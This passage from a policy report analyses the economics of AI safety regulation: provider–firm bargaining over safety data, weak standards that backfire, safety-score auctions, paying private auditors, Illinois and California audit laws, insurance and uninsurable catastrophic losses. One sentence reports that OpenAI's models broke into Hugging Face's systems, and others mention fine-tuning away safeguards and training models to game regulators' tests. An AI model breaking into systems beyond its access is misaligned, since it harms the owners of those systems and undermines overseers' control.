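βAb / (k + n^ρ)^(β+1) = λ

Solving for the sum gives the level every firm aims for, k_m = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β)). The firm adds only what is missing:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

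So when the provider does more, the firms do correspondingly less, until they add nothing at all.

### Ten firms and one provider

Suppose there are ten firms, ρ is 0.5, everyone pays the same price for data, and each firm wants a safety level of 8. Each firm pays a fixed subscription. The provider has half the bargaining power, so it charges each firm half of what that firm gains from using the model.

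With *n* units of data, the provider saves each firm √n units of its own, or 10√n across all ten. The provider collects half of that, 5√n, and pays for n − 1 units, because the model's safety before any extra training counts as the first unit. It stops when another unit would bring in no more than it costs:

5 / (2√n) = 1, so n = 6.25

The eleven companies together would gain the whole 10√n, so their joint profit is highest when n is 25.

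| | Provider's own choice | Best for joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's data (*n*) | 6.25 | 25 |
| What it is worth to each firm | 2.5 | 5 |
| Data each firm adds | 5.5 | 3 |
| Final safety level | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of the provider's data | 5.25 | 24 |
| Cost of the firms' data | 55 | 30 |
| Total cost | 60.25 | 54 |

The provider invests less than would maximize joint profit, but the chatbots are as safe as they would be at that level because the firms make up the difference. The companies lose 6.25 units of money, since ten firms separately collect data that the provider could have collected once.

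The firms could afford to fix this. Raising *n* to 25 would cost the provider 18.75 and bring in only 12.5 more in fees, while the firms would save 25 and keep half of it. If each firm paid the provider one extra unit, everyone would be better off. But the provider's safety data is a public good among its customers, because the provider has already paid for the data by the time it negotiates, and each firm benefits whether or not it contributed.

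A usage-based fee, which fits Anthropic's pricing better, makes the problem slightly worse. It raises the cost of every extra sale, so a firm pays the fee and also loses customers to its competitors. If the firms' services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each dollar the provider collects costs the firm about $1.23. The provider then captures less of the gain and cuts *n* to 4.1, and the total cost rises to 62.8.

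### When the product itself is less safe

Final safety falls short when the provider's best investment would raise the product's safety above the level at which firms stop adding data. This is more likely if accidents cost the firms little, because they then want little safety. The next table keeps the ten firms and the subscription, sets β to 1, and assumes that the firms hardly compete with each other.

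| Level each firm wants | Provider's choice of *n* | Final safety | Best *n* for joint profit | Final safety | Extra accident costs under the provider's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.25 | 8 | 25 | 8 | none |
| 4 | 6.25 | 4 | 18.6 | 4.31 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.64 | 2.15 | 7.37 | 2.71 | 26% |

In the last row the firms add nothing, so nobody makes up for what the provider leaves out.

These comparisons count only the companies' profits. An appendix adds uncompensated harm to consumers. If this harm is as large as the firms' own accident costs, data can prevent it equally well, and the firms' services are moderately similar, then the best safety level for everyone in the first example is about 10.6, but the firms still stop at 8. This is the externality described at the beginning of the report, and it can matter more than the bargaining problem because neither side has any reason to correct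 it.

Competition between the firms can raise or lower safety. A safer chatbot attracts customers from other agencies, so each firm values safety more than the industry as a whole does. With moderately similar services, the companies' joint profit would be highest at a safety level of only about 4.3 if they could also coordinate how much data the firms buy. But competition also gives each firm fewer sales over which to spread the cost of its data. If the number of firms doubles to 20 in the same market, final safety falls from 8 to 6.1, even though the provider raises *n* to 25. A regulator therefore can't count on getting safer products by encouraging more firms to enter.

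### How a weak rule can lower safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied a similar supply chain and found that a minimum safety standard for the downstream firm can make the product less safe than having no standard.

An earlier version of the paper by Laufer and colleagues contains a simple case with one provider and one firm. The provider builds a model with safety level *x*, at a cost of x². The firm raises the level to *y*, at a cost of (y − x)². A safer product earns more, and its revenue is *y*. If the two companies have agreed to split revenue equally, their profits are

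provider: y/2 − x²

firm: y/2 − (y − x)²

Without a rule, the firm earns most by adding 0.25 to whatever the provider built. The provider knows that anything it leaves out will be missing from the final product, so it builds to 0.25. The product reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Suppose the law requires the firm to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already does. The provider could carry on as before and still earn 0.1875. But if the provider does none of the work, the firm must either do it all or leave the market. Doing it all brings the firm 0.245 in revenue and costs 0.2401, so the firm stays for a profit of 0.0049. The provider earns 0.245 at no cost, and the product is less safe than before the law.

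| Rule | Provider builds to | Final safety | Provider's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Firm must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Firm must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Provider must reach 0.50 and firm 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

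The rule reduces safety most when the standard is just above 0.375, where the provider first finds it profitable to invest nothing in safety. A standard of 0.38 lowers safety by 24%. A standard below 0.375 has no effect, and one above 0.5 can't lower safety, because the firm has to exceed the old safety level to stay in business. A strict standard that applies only to the firm makes the product safer, but the provider takes all the profit.

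When the law sets suitable standards for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. A promise between them would not achieve this, because if the provider voluntarily built to a safety level of 0.5, the firm would add only 0.25 and keep the savings. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation, since a law can make their partners keep an agreement they would otherwise break.

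The result doesn't depend on the numbers in this example. Assuming that costs rise with the square of effort, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the firm will backfire whenever both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule. They also simulated three ways for the companies to bargain over the revenue split after learning of the rule but before investing, and some weak standards still backfired.

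### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy finds no such effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of detail about competition and bargaining. The example shows that the way the provider earns its money is enough to explain the difference.

In the backfiring example, the provider receives a share of revenue and the firm pays its own safety costs, so the provider can shift work onto the firm without losing income. In the ten-firm example, the provider negotiates its fee after it has invested, and the fee depends on what each firm gains after paying for its own data. The firms therefore pay the provider less if it leaves more work to them.

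The rule no longer backfires if the provider receives half of the firm's profit, y − (y − x)², instead of half of its revenue, and nothing else changes. Without a rule, the provider builds to 0.25, the firm adds 0.5, and the product reaches 0.75. The provider's profit is again 0.1875. If the law required 0.74 and the provider built nothing, the firm's profit would be 0.74 − 0.74², or 0.192. The provider's half would be 0.096, which is less than 0.1875, so the provider keeps building.

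The firms also behave differently before any rule exists. In the backfiring example, the firm adds a fixed amount and fills a gap only if the law requires it. The travel agencies fill the gap anyway, because each wants a certain total. A legal minimum below that total requires nothing more of them, so it gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back.

The better model for a real market may depend on its contracts. A large customer that negotiates its own price can demand a discount for doing extra safety work, as in Tsoy's model. A small firm that pays the published price can't demand that discount, so the provider has more freedom to leave safety work to the firm. A weak rule aimed at small firms is therefore more likely to backfire.

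### Audits, fines and subsidies

In both models, an audit is a minimum safety level that the audited company must meet. The table shows the effects of several measures in the example of ten firms that each want a safety level of 8, again with β at 1. Costs include any part the government pays.

| Measure | Provider's data (*n*) | Each firm adds | Final safety | Total data cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
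| None | 6.25 | 5.5 | 8 | 60.25 |
| Provider must use 25 units | 25 | 3 | 8 | 54 |
| Firms must reach level 10 | 6.25 | 7.5 | 10 | 80.25 |
| Both requirements | 25 | 5 | 10 | 74 |
| Fines double the firms' accident costs | 6.25 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 93.4 |
| Government pays half the provider's data cost | 25 | 3 | 8 | 54 |
| Government pays a quarter of all data costs | 6.25 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 72.6 |

Auditing only the provider saves money here but doesn't make the chatbots safer, because the firms cut back their own safety spending. It would improve safety only if the law required more than 64 units, since 64 units produce a safety level of √64 = 8, which the firms already reach. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the same kind of rule does improve safety because the firm doesn't cut back.

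Auditing only the firms is expensive in one model and can backfire in the other. Suitable standards for both the provider and the firms work in either model, so they are the safest choice for a regulator who doesn't know which model is right. But the provider may not welcome them. In the ten-firm example, requiring 25 units lowers the provider's profit by 6.25, although the industry as a whole gains. Very strict standards could also drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using AI.

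Fines for accidents improve safety, but the firms do all the extra work. The provider's data is valuable to the firms because it saves them from buying their own, and a fine doesn't change the price of data. So the provider has no reason to use more data unless the firms have stopped adding any. Fines also reduce profits, which may slow the adoption of AI. Laufer and colleagues model penalties only for missing the standard, not for accidents, and the penalties are harsh enough that every company meets it.

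The provider in the example captures only half the benefit of its data, so a government subsidy for half the cost would lead it to make the best choice for joint profit. The subsidy costs the government 12 units, which it could recover with a fixed tax of 1.2 units on each firm, because the firms gain 12.5 units from the extra data. However, the chatbots would be no safer than before. A subsidy for everyone, like the 25% tax credit that ARI proposes, raises safety by 15% but leaves the provider's contribution unchanged.

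In the simple backfiring example, paying half the provider's costs would raise final safety from 0.5 to 0.75. Whether such a subsidy improves safety or only saves money therefore depends on how customers respond when their provider does more safety work. Researchers could test this by checking whether firms buy less safety data after a provider releases a safer model.

Subsidies for computing power are harder to assess. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) model a provider and two competing firms that pay to adapt its AI model. They find that subsidising the computing used for this adaptation benefits consumers only if computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. Their analysis covers product quality and leaves out accidents, but it suggests that cheaper training doesn't always help the public. Beijing's city government already commits 100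 million yuan a year to computing subsidies for companies that work with large AI models.

In an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer cautions that the backfiring model doesn't establish whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. Neither model uses data on what companies spend, so the numbers in these examples illustrate how incentives work but can't be used to predict the effect of a particular law.

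### Making the provider liable

If the provider spends too little on safety because it doesn't pay for accidents, an obvious remedy is to make it liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard argument from the economics of accident law: when several parties can reduce a harm, any party the law exempts from liability is likely to invest too little in doing so.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, has drafted a model bill for US states. The bill would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full damages from any one of the companies responsible.

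In Tsoy's model, however, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees that firms pay. The provider charges more to cover its expected losses, the firms accept the higher fees because they no longer bear those losses, and everyone invests as much in safety as before. This result assumes that the provider and each firm can bargain freely over both the fee and the firm's own safety work.

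When new liability makes companies pay for harm that victims used to bear, accidents become more expensive for the supply chain as a whole, and safety investment usually rises. The exception is when most of the new cost comes from accidents that more data can't prevent, because the companies then earn less from each sale and have less reason to invest.

Joint and several liability can create new liability of this kind. Suppose a travel agency's chatbot causes $10 million of harm, and the agency has only $2 million. If only the agency is liable, the victims lose $8 million. If they can also sue the model's provider, the two companies together bear the whole loss, so both have a reason to consider how to prevent it when they negotiate. The bill's exception for altered models could weaken this effect, because a provider might argue that the agency substantially altered the model by training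 it.

### Catastrophes, imperfect audits and weakened safeguards

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller accidents that become predictably rarer as training data grows. A travel agency can count complaints to estimate what a safer model is worth, but nobody can do that for a disaster that has never happened, so customers are unlikely to pay higher fees to prevent one. Most of the victims would also be people outside these firms. The provider's under-investment could therefore be much greater for catastrophic risks than in the ten-firm example, and its customers might not make up for it.

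Both models also assume that the regulator knows exactly how safe each product is and that no company can evade the rules. In practice, a regulator has to rely on auditors with incentives of their own and on imperfect tests, such as toxicity classifiers.

In both economic models, firms can only add to the provider's safety work. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that further training can also weaken an AI model's safeguards, especially when firms can download and change the model. A firm might do this deliberately if refusals annoy its customers. An audit of the provider would miss the change, so a regulator would also have to test the finished product.

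## Auctions, auditors and insurance as ways to pay for safety

A pass/fail safety standard gives an AI developer a reason to reach the standard but no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a contest. Each developer would have to submit its model to a regulator before release, and the regulator would score how well the model meets requirements such as safety or fairness. The regulator would reject any model below a threshold and pair the rest at random. Both developers in a pair could release their models, and the one with the higher score would also get a reward.

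### Competing to exceed the threshold

In an all-pay auction every bidder pays, not only the winner as in an ordinary auction. The safety contest works this way because a developer's bid is the money it has already spent making its model safer, which it can't get back if a competitor scores higher.

Let p be the cost of just reaching the threshold, D the value to a developer of releasing its model, and v the value it puts on the reward. If it spends *b*, it ends up with

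−b if b is less than p

D − b if it passes and loses the contest

D + v − b if it passes and wins

Without the reward, spending more than p only adds to the cost, so every developer that enters spends exactly p. With the reward, extra spending also raises the chance of winning. Each developer knows its own v but not its competitor's. Let F(z) be the chance that the competitor values the reward at less than z, and f(z) the rate at which that chance rises with z. If developers who value the reward more also spend more, then spending as much as someone with valuation z wins with probability F(z). A slightly higher z adds v × f(z) to the expected reward and b′(z) to the cost. The developer does best where the two are equal, and in equilibrium that happens at its own valuation, so b′(v) = v × f(v). A developer with no interest in the reward spends p. Adding up from there gives

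b(v) = p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

The part after p is positive for anyone who values the reward at all, so every such developer exceeds the threshold.

Suppose two developers must each spend $4 million to pass, and each values the reward at between nothing and $10 million, with every value equally likely. Then F(v) is v/10 and the formula becomes 4 + v²/20. A developer that values the reward at $8 million spends $7.2 million and beats one that values it at $4 million, which spends $4.8 million. The table shows why the winner stops at $7.2 million.

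| Spending above the threshold | Chance of winning | Expected reward | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | nothing | nothing |
| $1.8m | 60% | $4.8m | $3.0m |
| $3.2m | 80% | $6.4m | $3.2m |
| $5.0m | 100% | $8.0m | $3.0m |

Bornstein and colleagues report that the contest raises spending on compliance by 20% and participation by 15%, compared with a regulator who approves every model that passes and offers no further reward. No developers took part, and the figures come from applying the formulas to assumed distributions of valuations. The researchers also simulated 100,000 contests and confirmed that a developer does worse if it departs from the formula.

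The gains depend on how much it costs to reach the threshold. If that cost is half of the most that any developer could gain, and valuations are evenly spread, average spending rises by about 12% under the paper's formula. Participation hardly changes when the threshold is very cheap to reach, because almost everyone enters anyway, or when it is very expensive, because almost nobody does.

Neither figure measures safety directly. A developer can't release a model without entering, so higher participation means more AI models on the market. Extra spending also has diminishing returns. For the invented product from the beginning of the report, raising a $3.5 million safety budget by 20% lowers the probability of an accident only from 5.0% to 4.3%. A regulator could also increase spending without paying anyone, by raising the threshold. In the two-developer example, developers spend about $5.7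 million on average, and a threshold that cost $5.7 million to reach would produce the same average among those who stayed in the market. The contest is more attractive if a higher threshold would drive out many useful products.

### What the winner gets, and for what

Bornstein and colleagues suggest tax credits or faster approval as rewards, and mention a credit of $10,000. No developer will spend more on exceeding the threshold than the reward is worth to it, so $10,000 would not affect a company with a billion-dollar research budget. Faster approval could be worth much more. Anthropic took in about $1.25 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model raised that by 5%, releasing it two weeks early would bring in about $125 million extra. But faster approval gives the regulator less time to examine the model.

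Cash has another drawback, because competitors would value it about equally and know it. If two developers both valued a reward at $8 million, each would choose a random extra amount to spend, between nothing and $8 million. Each would spend an extra $4 million on average, but neither could expect to profit from the contest, so the reward would attract few developers who would otherwise have stayed out.

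The contest also needs a safety score that developers can't easily manipulate. The paper's experiment used a simple score, the difference in error rates between racial groups for image classifiers trained to identify people's gender. As the minority group's share of the training images rose from 5% to 50%, the difference fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This supports the paper's assumption that better compliance costs more, at least when the developer has to buy more data. A general AI model may be good at refusing to help with weapons but bad at protecting privacy, so giving it a single score requires the regulator to decide how much each matters.

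Bornstein and colleagues cite the Future of Life Institute's safety index, in which experts grade AI companies, as evidence that scoring is feasible. Such grades may help readers, but a company that lost a valuable reward by a fraction of a point would dispute them. The paper leaves the design of a reliable evaluation to future work and suggests that audits and the threat of legal action could keep developers honest.

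A developer could train its model to do well on the regulator's tests without making it safer elsewhere, just as filtering by Perspective scores could continue after most of the real toxicity had gone. It could also enter several cheap models that barely pass, so that its main model is more likely to face a weak opponent. If the contest is repeated, a developer may submit a half-finished model early for a chance at the reward, and Bornstein and colleagues suggest limiting the number of entries. The contest also penalises sharing, because a developer that publishes a good safety method helps its competitors beat it.

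No regulator has run such a contest for AI. The nearest attempt was a draft of a California bill, SB 813. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the draft would have created a minimum standard and an advanced one for systems that "substantially" exceed the minimum. The final law has no advanced standard.

### Buying oversight from a private regulator

Whoever runs the tests needs staff who understand the newest models, and governments find it hard to hire them. To address this, Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. These regulators would compete for customers, which would give them a reason to find cheaper and better ways of checking AI systems.

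Competition for customers could also reward the most lenient regulator. To prevent that, the government would set the results that every private regulator must achieve, and the regulators would compete only on price and method. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) gives the example of a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. The government could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose customers exceeded that rate.

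This works best where harm is frequent enough to count. A government can compare accident rates after a few million miles of driving. It can't compare two regulators of advanced AI by how many catastrophes their customers have caused, because the number should be zero for both until it is too late to prevent one.

### Paying auditors for what they catch or what they miss

Even when harm is frequent, private regulators need a reason to look for it carefully. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways for a government to pay these regulators, whose job is to audit AI companies. Under "bounty incentives", a regulator earns money only when it catches a company behaving unsafely. Under "vigilant incentives", it earns the money by default and loses it if the government finds that it missed unsafe behavior.

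An auditor in the model chooses to be careful or careless. Careful auditing costs 1 unit more and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while careless auditing catches none. The auditor's payment is 1.2 units. Each auditor oversees two competing companies, and under the vigilant scheme it keeps the payment only if it catches every unsafe one. Companies can see how careful their auditor is before deciding how to behave. The table shows what the auditor earns after costs.

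| What the companies do | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, careful auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always act unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row describes companies that respond to the risk of being caught. A careful auditor deters them from acting unsafely, so it finds no violations, earns no bounty and loses its whole investment. Raising the bounty to 2 would make careful auditing profitable against companies that always act unsafely (0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2), but a careful auditor of companies that can be deterred would still lose 1.

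Under vigilant incentives, the same auditor earns 0.2 by being careful and nothing by being careless. If careless auditors catch unsafe companies with probability q, the payment has to be more than

1 / (1 − q²)

times the extra cost of careful work. That is just over 1 if they catch nobody and 1.33 if they catch half by luck.

Bova and colleagues also simulated how behaviour spreads among 50 auditors and 50 AI companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. With bounties, auditors stopped investing and companies behaved as if there were no regulation. With vigilant incentives, many auditors invested and unsafe behaviour became less common, though it did not disappear. The first row of the table shows part of the reason it persisted. Once companies are safe out of habit, a careless auditor earns one unit more than a careful one, so auditors relax and unsafe behaviour can return.

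Vigilant incentives depend on the government finding out what the auditors missed, and the model assumes that it always does. If it discovered only a quarter of the misses, a careless auditor would keep the payment three times out of four, and careful work would be profitable only if the payment were more than four times its extra cost. No payment would be large enough for dangers that no government can detect independently. Bova and colleagues accept that the scheme needs a government with its own expertise and monitoring, but regulatory markets were partly meant to make up for a lack of both.

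Private auditors do better than direct government regulation in the model because a government inspector, while deterring more unsafe behaviour, also punishes companies when society would prefer them to move fast and take the risk. But the model measures what society prefers by the combined benefit to the AI companies, which leaves out harm to everyone else. When Bova and colleagues add such harm, set at 20% of the benefits of faster AI, excessive regulation becomes much less of a concern and stronger deterrence looks better.

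Each payment scheme creates its own opportunities for cheating. Auditors paid a bounty for finding violations could invent or exaggerate them. Auditors who lose money when they miss a violation could help the company hide it. Honest auditors may avoid a scheme in which one difficult case could ruin their business. AI companies may also pay more to auditors they expect to be lenient, and that extra pay could outweigh anything the government offers.

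### Independent auditors in American law

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law in July 2026. Starting in January 2028, it will require audits of companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

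Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays its auditor. It can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can read unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish it with any redactions it can justify.

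A fixed fee avoids the problems of a bounty, but it pays a careless auditor as much as a careful one, which makes carelessness more profitable in the model by Bova and colleagues. Even with the ban on paying for a good result, auditors still have an interest in being hired again next year. Illinois could give them more reason to be careful by fining them for serious misses, because the ban covers only what developers pay.

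The scope of the audit may matter more than the fee. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law, including the safety framework the developer wrote, and whether its internal controls work. The law lists ten topics for the framework, such as how the company identifies dangerous abilities, but the developer decides how strict to be, so a company that promises less has an easier audit. Penalties are also small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $3 million about every 50 minutes.

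Legal risk gives developers another reason to want a mild audit report. The law firm Cooley warns in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that audits may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It recommends that companies review the role of legal privilege, the rules that keep some communications with lawyers secret. The same risk could also increase safety spending, since a company that knows a plaintiff may read about a weakness has a reason to fix it first.

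California chose a voluntary system for AI auditing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to decide which auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations, meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law, shows that no developer has to hire one. As in Illinois, the company under review may pay the verifier a market rate but can't tie payment to the outcome. The agency must also set rules for removing a verifier that has conflicts of interest or misrepresents its findings.

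AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law. From 2029 they must register with the state, and they can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. AB 1405 is closer to vigilant incentives than the Illinois law is, because a removed auditor loses future income. How well it works will depend on how often the state discovers bad audits.

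OpenAI supported both California laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. A software industry group opposed the laws because they would add separate state rules while national and international standards were still developing. Other states have gone less far. Virginia ordered a study of independent verifiers in April 2026, and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom (2026), a group that promotes the idea. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, comes closest to Clark and Hadfield's proposal. Under the bill, the federal government would license verifiers and large developers would have to hire them (DLA Piper, 2026).

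Auditors may depend on developers even when developers pay them no fee, because serious checking is expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, to investigate how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. METR also relied on a model from the same family as those involved in the break-in. Using OpenAI's credits doesn't show that METR was biased, but an investigator who needs another $400,000 for a follow-up has to ask the company under investigation. A fund that all developers pay into but don't control would avoid this.

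### A certificate as a legal defence

California's system is voluntary, so companies need a reason to use it. An early version of the bill offered a strong one. If a certified AI system injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers dropped this presumption, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

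The dropped provision would have made certificates valuable whether or not they were deserved. For example, a developer with a 40% chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit would save $40 million on average if a certificate cut that chance to 20%. After costs, it would gain $5 million by using a strict verifier that charged $5 million and required $30 million of improvements, and $39 million by using a lenient one that charged $1 million and required none. It would choose the lenient verifier unless the improvements themselves reduced its expected legal losses by a further $34 million or the state removed lenient verifiers.

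The final rule weakens this incentive because the victim's lawyers can attack a poor audit. The rule also gives companies less reason to volunteer for an audit, since a developer that expects an unfavourable finding may prefer not to have one.

Illinois legislators have considered a broader liability shield. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill separate from the audit law, was introduced in February 2026. That version would free a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Publishing those documents costs little. A developer that was careless but not reckless would then pay for almost none of the damage, so it would have much less reason to pay for prevention.

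### Insurance premiums as a price on risk

An insurer collects a premium whether or not anything goes wrong but, unlike most auditors, loses money if it overlooks a danger that later leads to a claim. This resembles the vigilant scheme, except that the accident exposes the insurer's mistake, so no government has to find it.

Insurance also turns a possible loss into a yearly bill that managers can measure. In the earlier invented example, a product could cause an accident costing $100 million. Suppose the law makes the company pay for all the harm and carry full insurance. If the insurer could see exactly how much each safety measure reduced the risk, the company would spend the socially best amount on safety, $3.5 million, and its premium would be $5 million, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. If the insurer could see nothing, it would have to charge careful and careless companies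 the same, so the company would spend nothing on safety and the insurer would need $10 million to break even. If discounts reflected 80% of the real reduction in risk, the company would spend $2.4 million on safety.

Insurers can reward safety with lower premiums only to the extent that they can measure it. They can price car insurance because millions of drivers have accidents every year. For AI they have little comparable data, and the models change faster than claims arrive. An insurer can ask for tests, incident records and working safeguards, but it faces the same scoring problem as the regulator in the auction. A developer may also hide near misses to keep its premium low, although an insurer that discovers a serious lie can often refuse to pay.

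Some insurers have begun to cover AI risks, while others have moved to exclude them. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. That November the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard exclusions for generative AI drafted by Verisk, which supplies policy wording. An exclusion leaves the risk with the insured company, which may encourage it to take care, but the insurer then has no financial reason to check how the company manages that risk.

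The leading developers need far more cover than this market offers. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. At New Mexico's rate, the eight states' lawsuits could cost OpenAI roughly $11 billion, and even $300 million is less than 3% of that.

### Losses too large to insure

Insurers normally rely on accidents happening at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will almost never face more than 25. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that it fails for all of them at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but if the model fails, the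 insurer owes $10 billion at once. It therefore has to hold far more money in reserve, charge much more or refuse the business.

The damage from a catastrophe can also exceed everything the developer owns. A company worth $100 billion might face a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the owners can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is only $10 million a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $50 million a year would save society more than it cost, but the owners would lose money on it. A more valuable company has more to lose and therefore more reason to be careful, but its owners lose nothing more if the damage goes beyond what would bankrupt it.

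Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers are willing to cover. A developer could also limit its liability by putting its riskiest model into a small subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent company responsible.

The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since 1957. Each operator buys private insurance, and after a serious accident every operator must contribute to a shared fund. Together these can pay about $16 billion, which is also the legal limit on the industry's liability. A shared fund for AI would give developers a financial reason to care about their competitors' safety and to share methods that prevent accidents, whereas the auction discourages sharing. However, it would also give each developer a reason to let the others pay for those methods. A liability cap like the nuclear industry's would still leave the public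 to bear any losses above it.

A government could instead charge developers for catastrophic risk in advance, whether or not an accident happens. For $1 trillion of possible damage, a fair yearly charge would be $1 million if the chance were one in a million, $100 million if it were one in 10,000, and $10 billion if it were one in 100. Developers would argue for the lowest estimate, and METR's review of Anthropic shows how little evidence there is to settle the argument.
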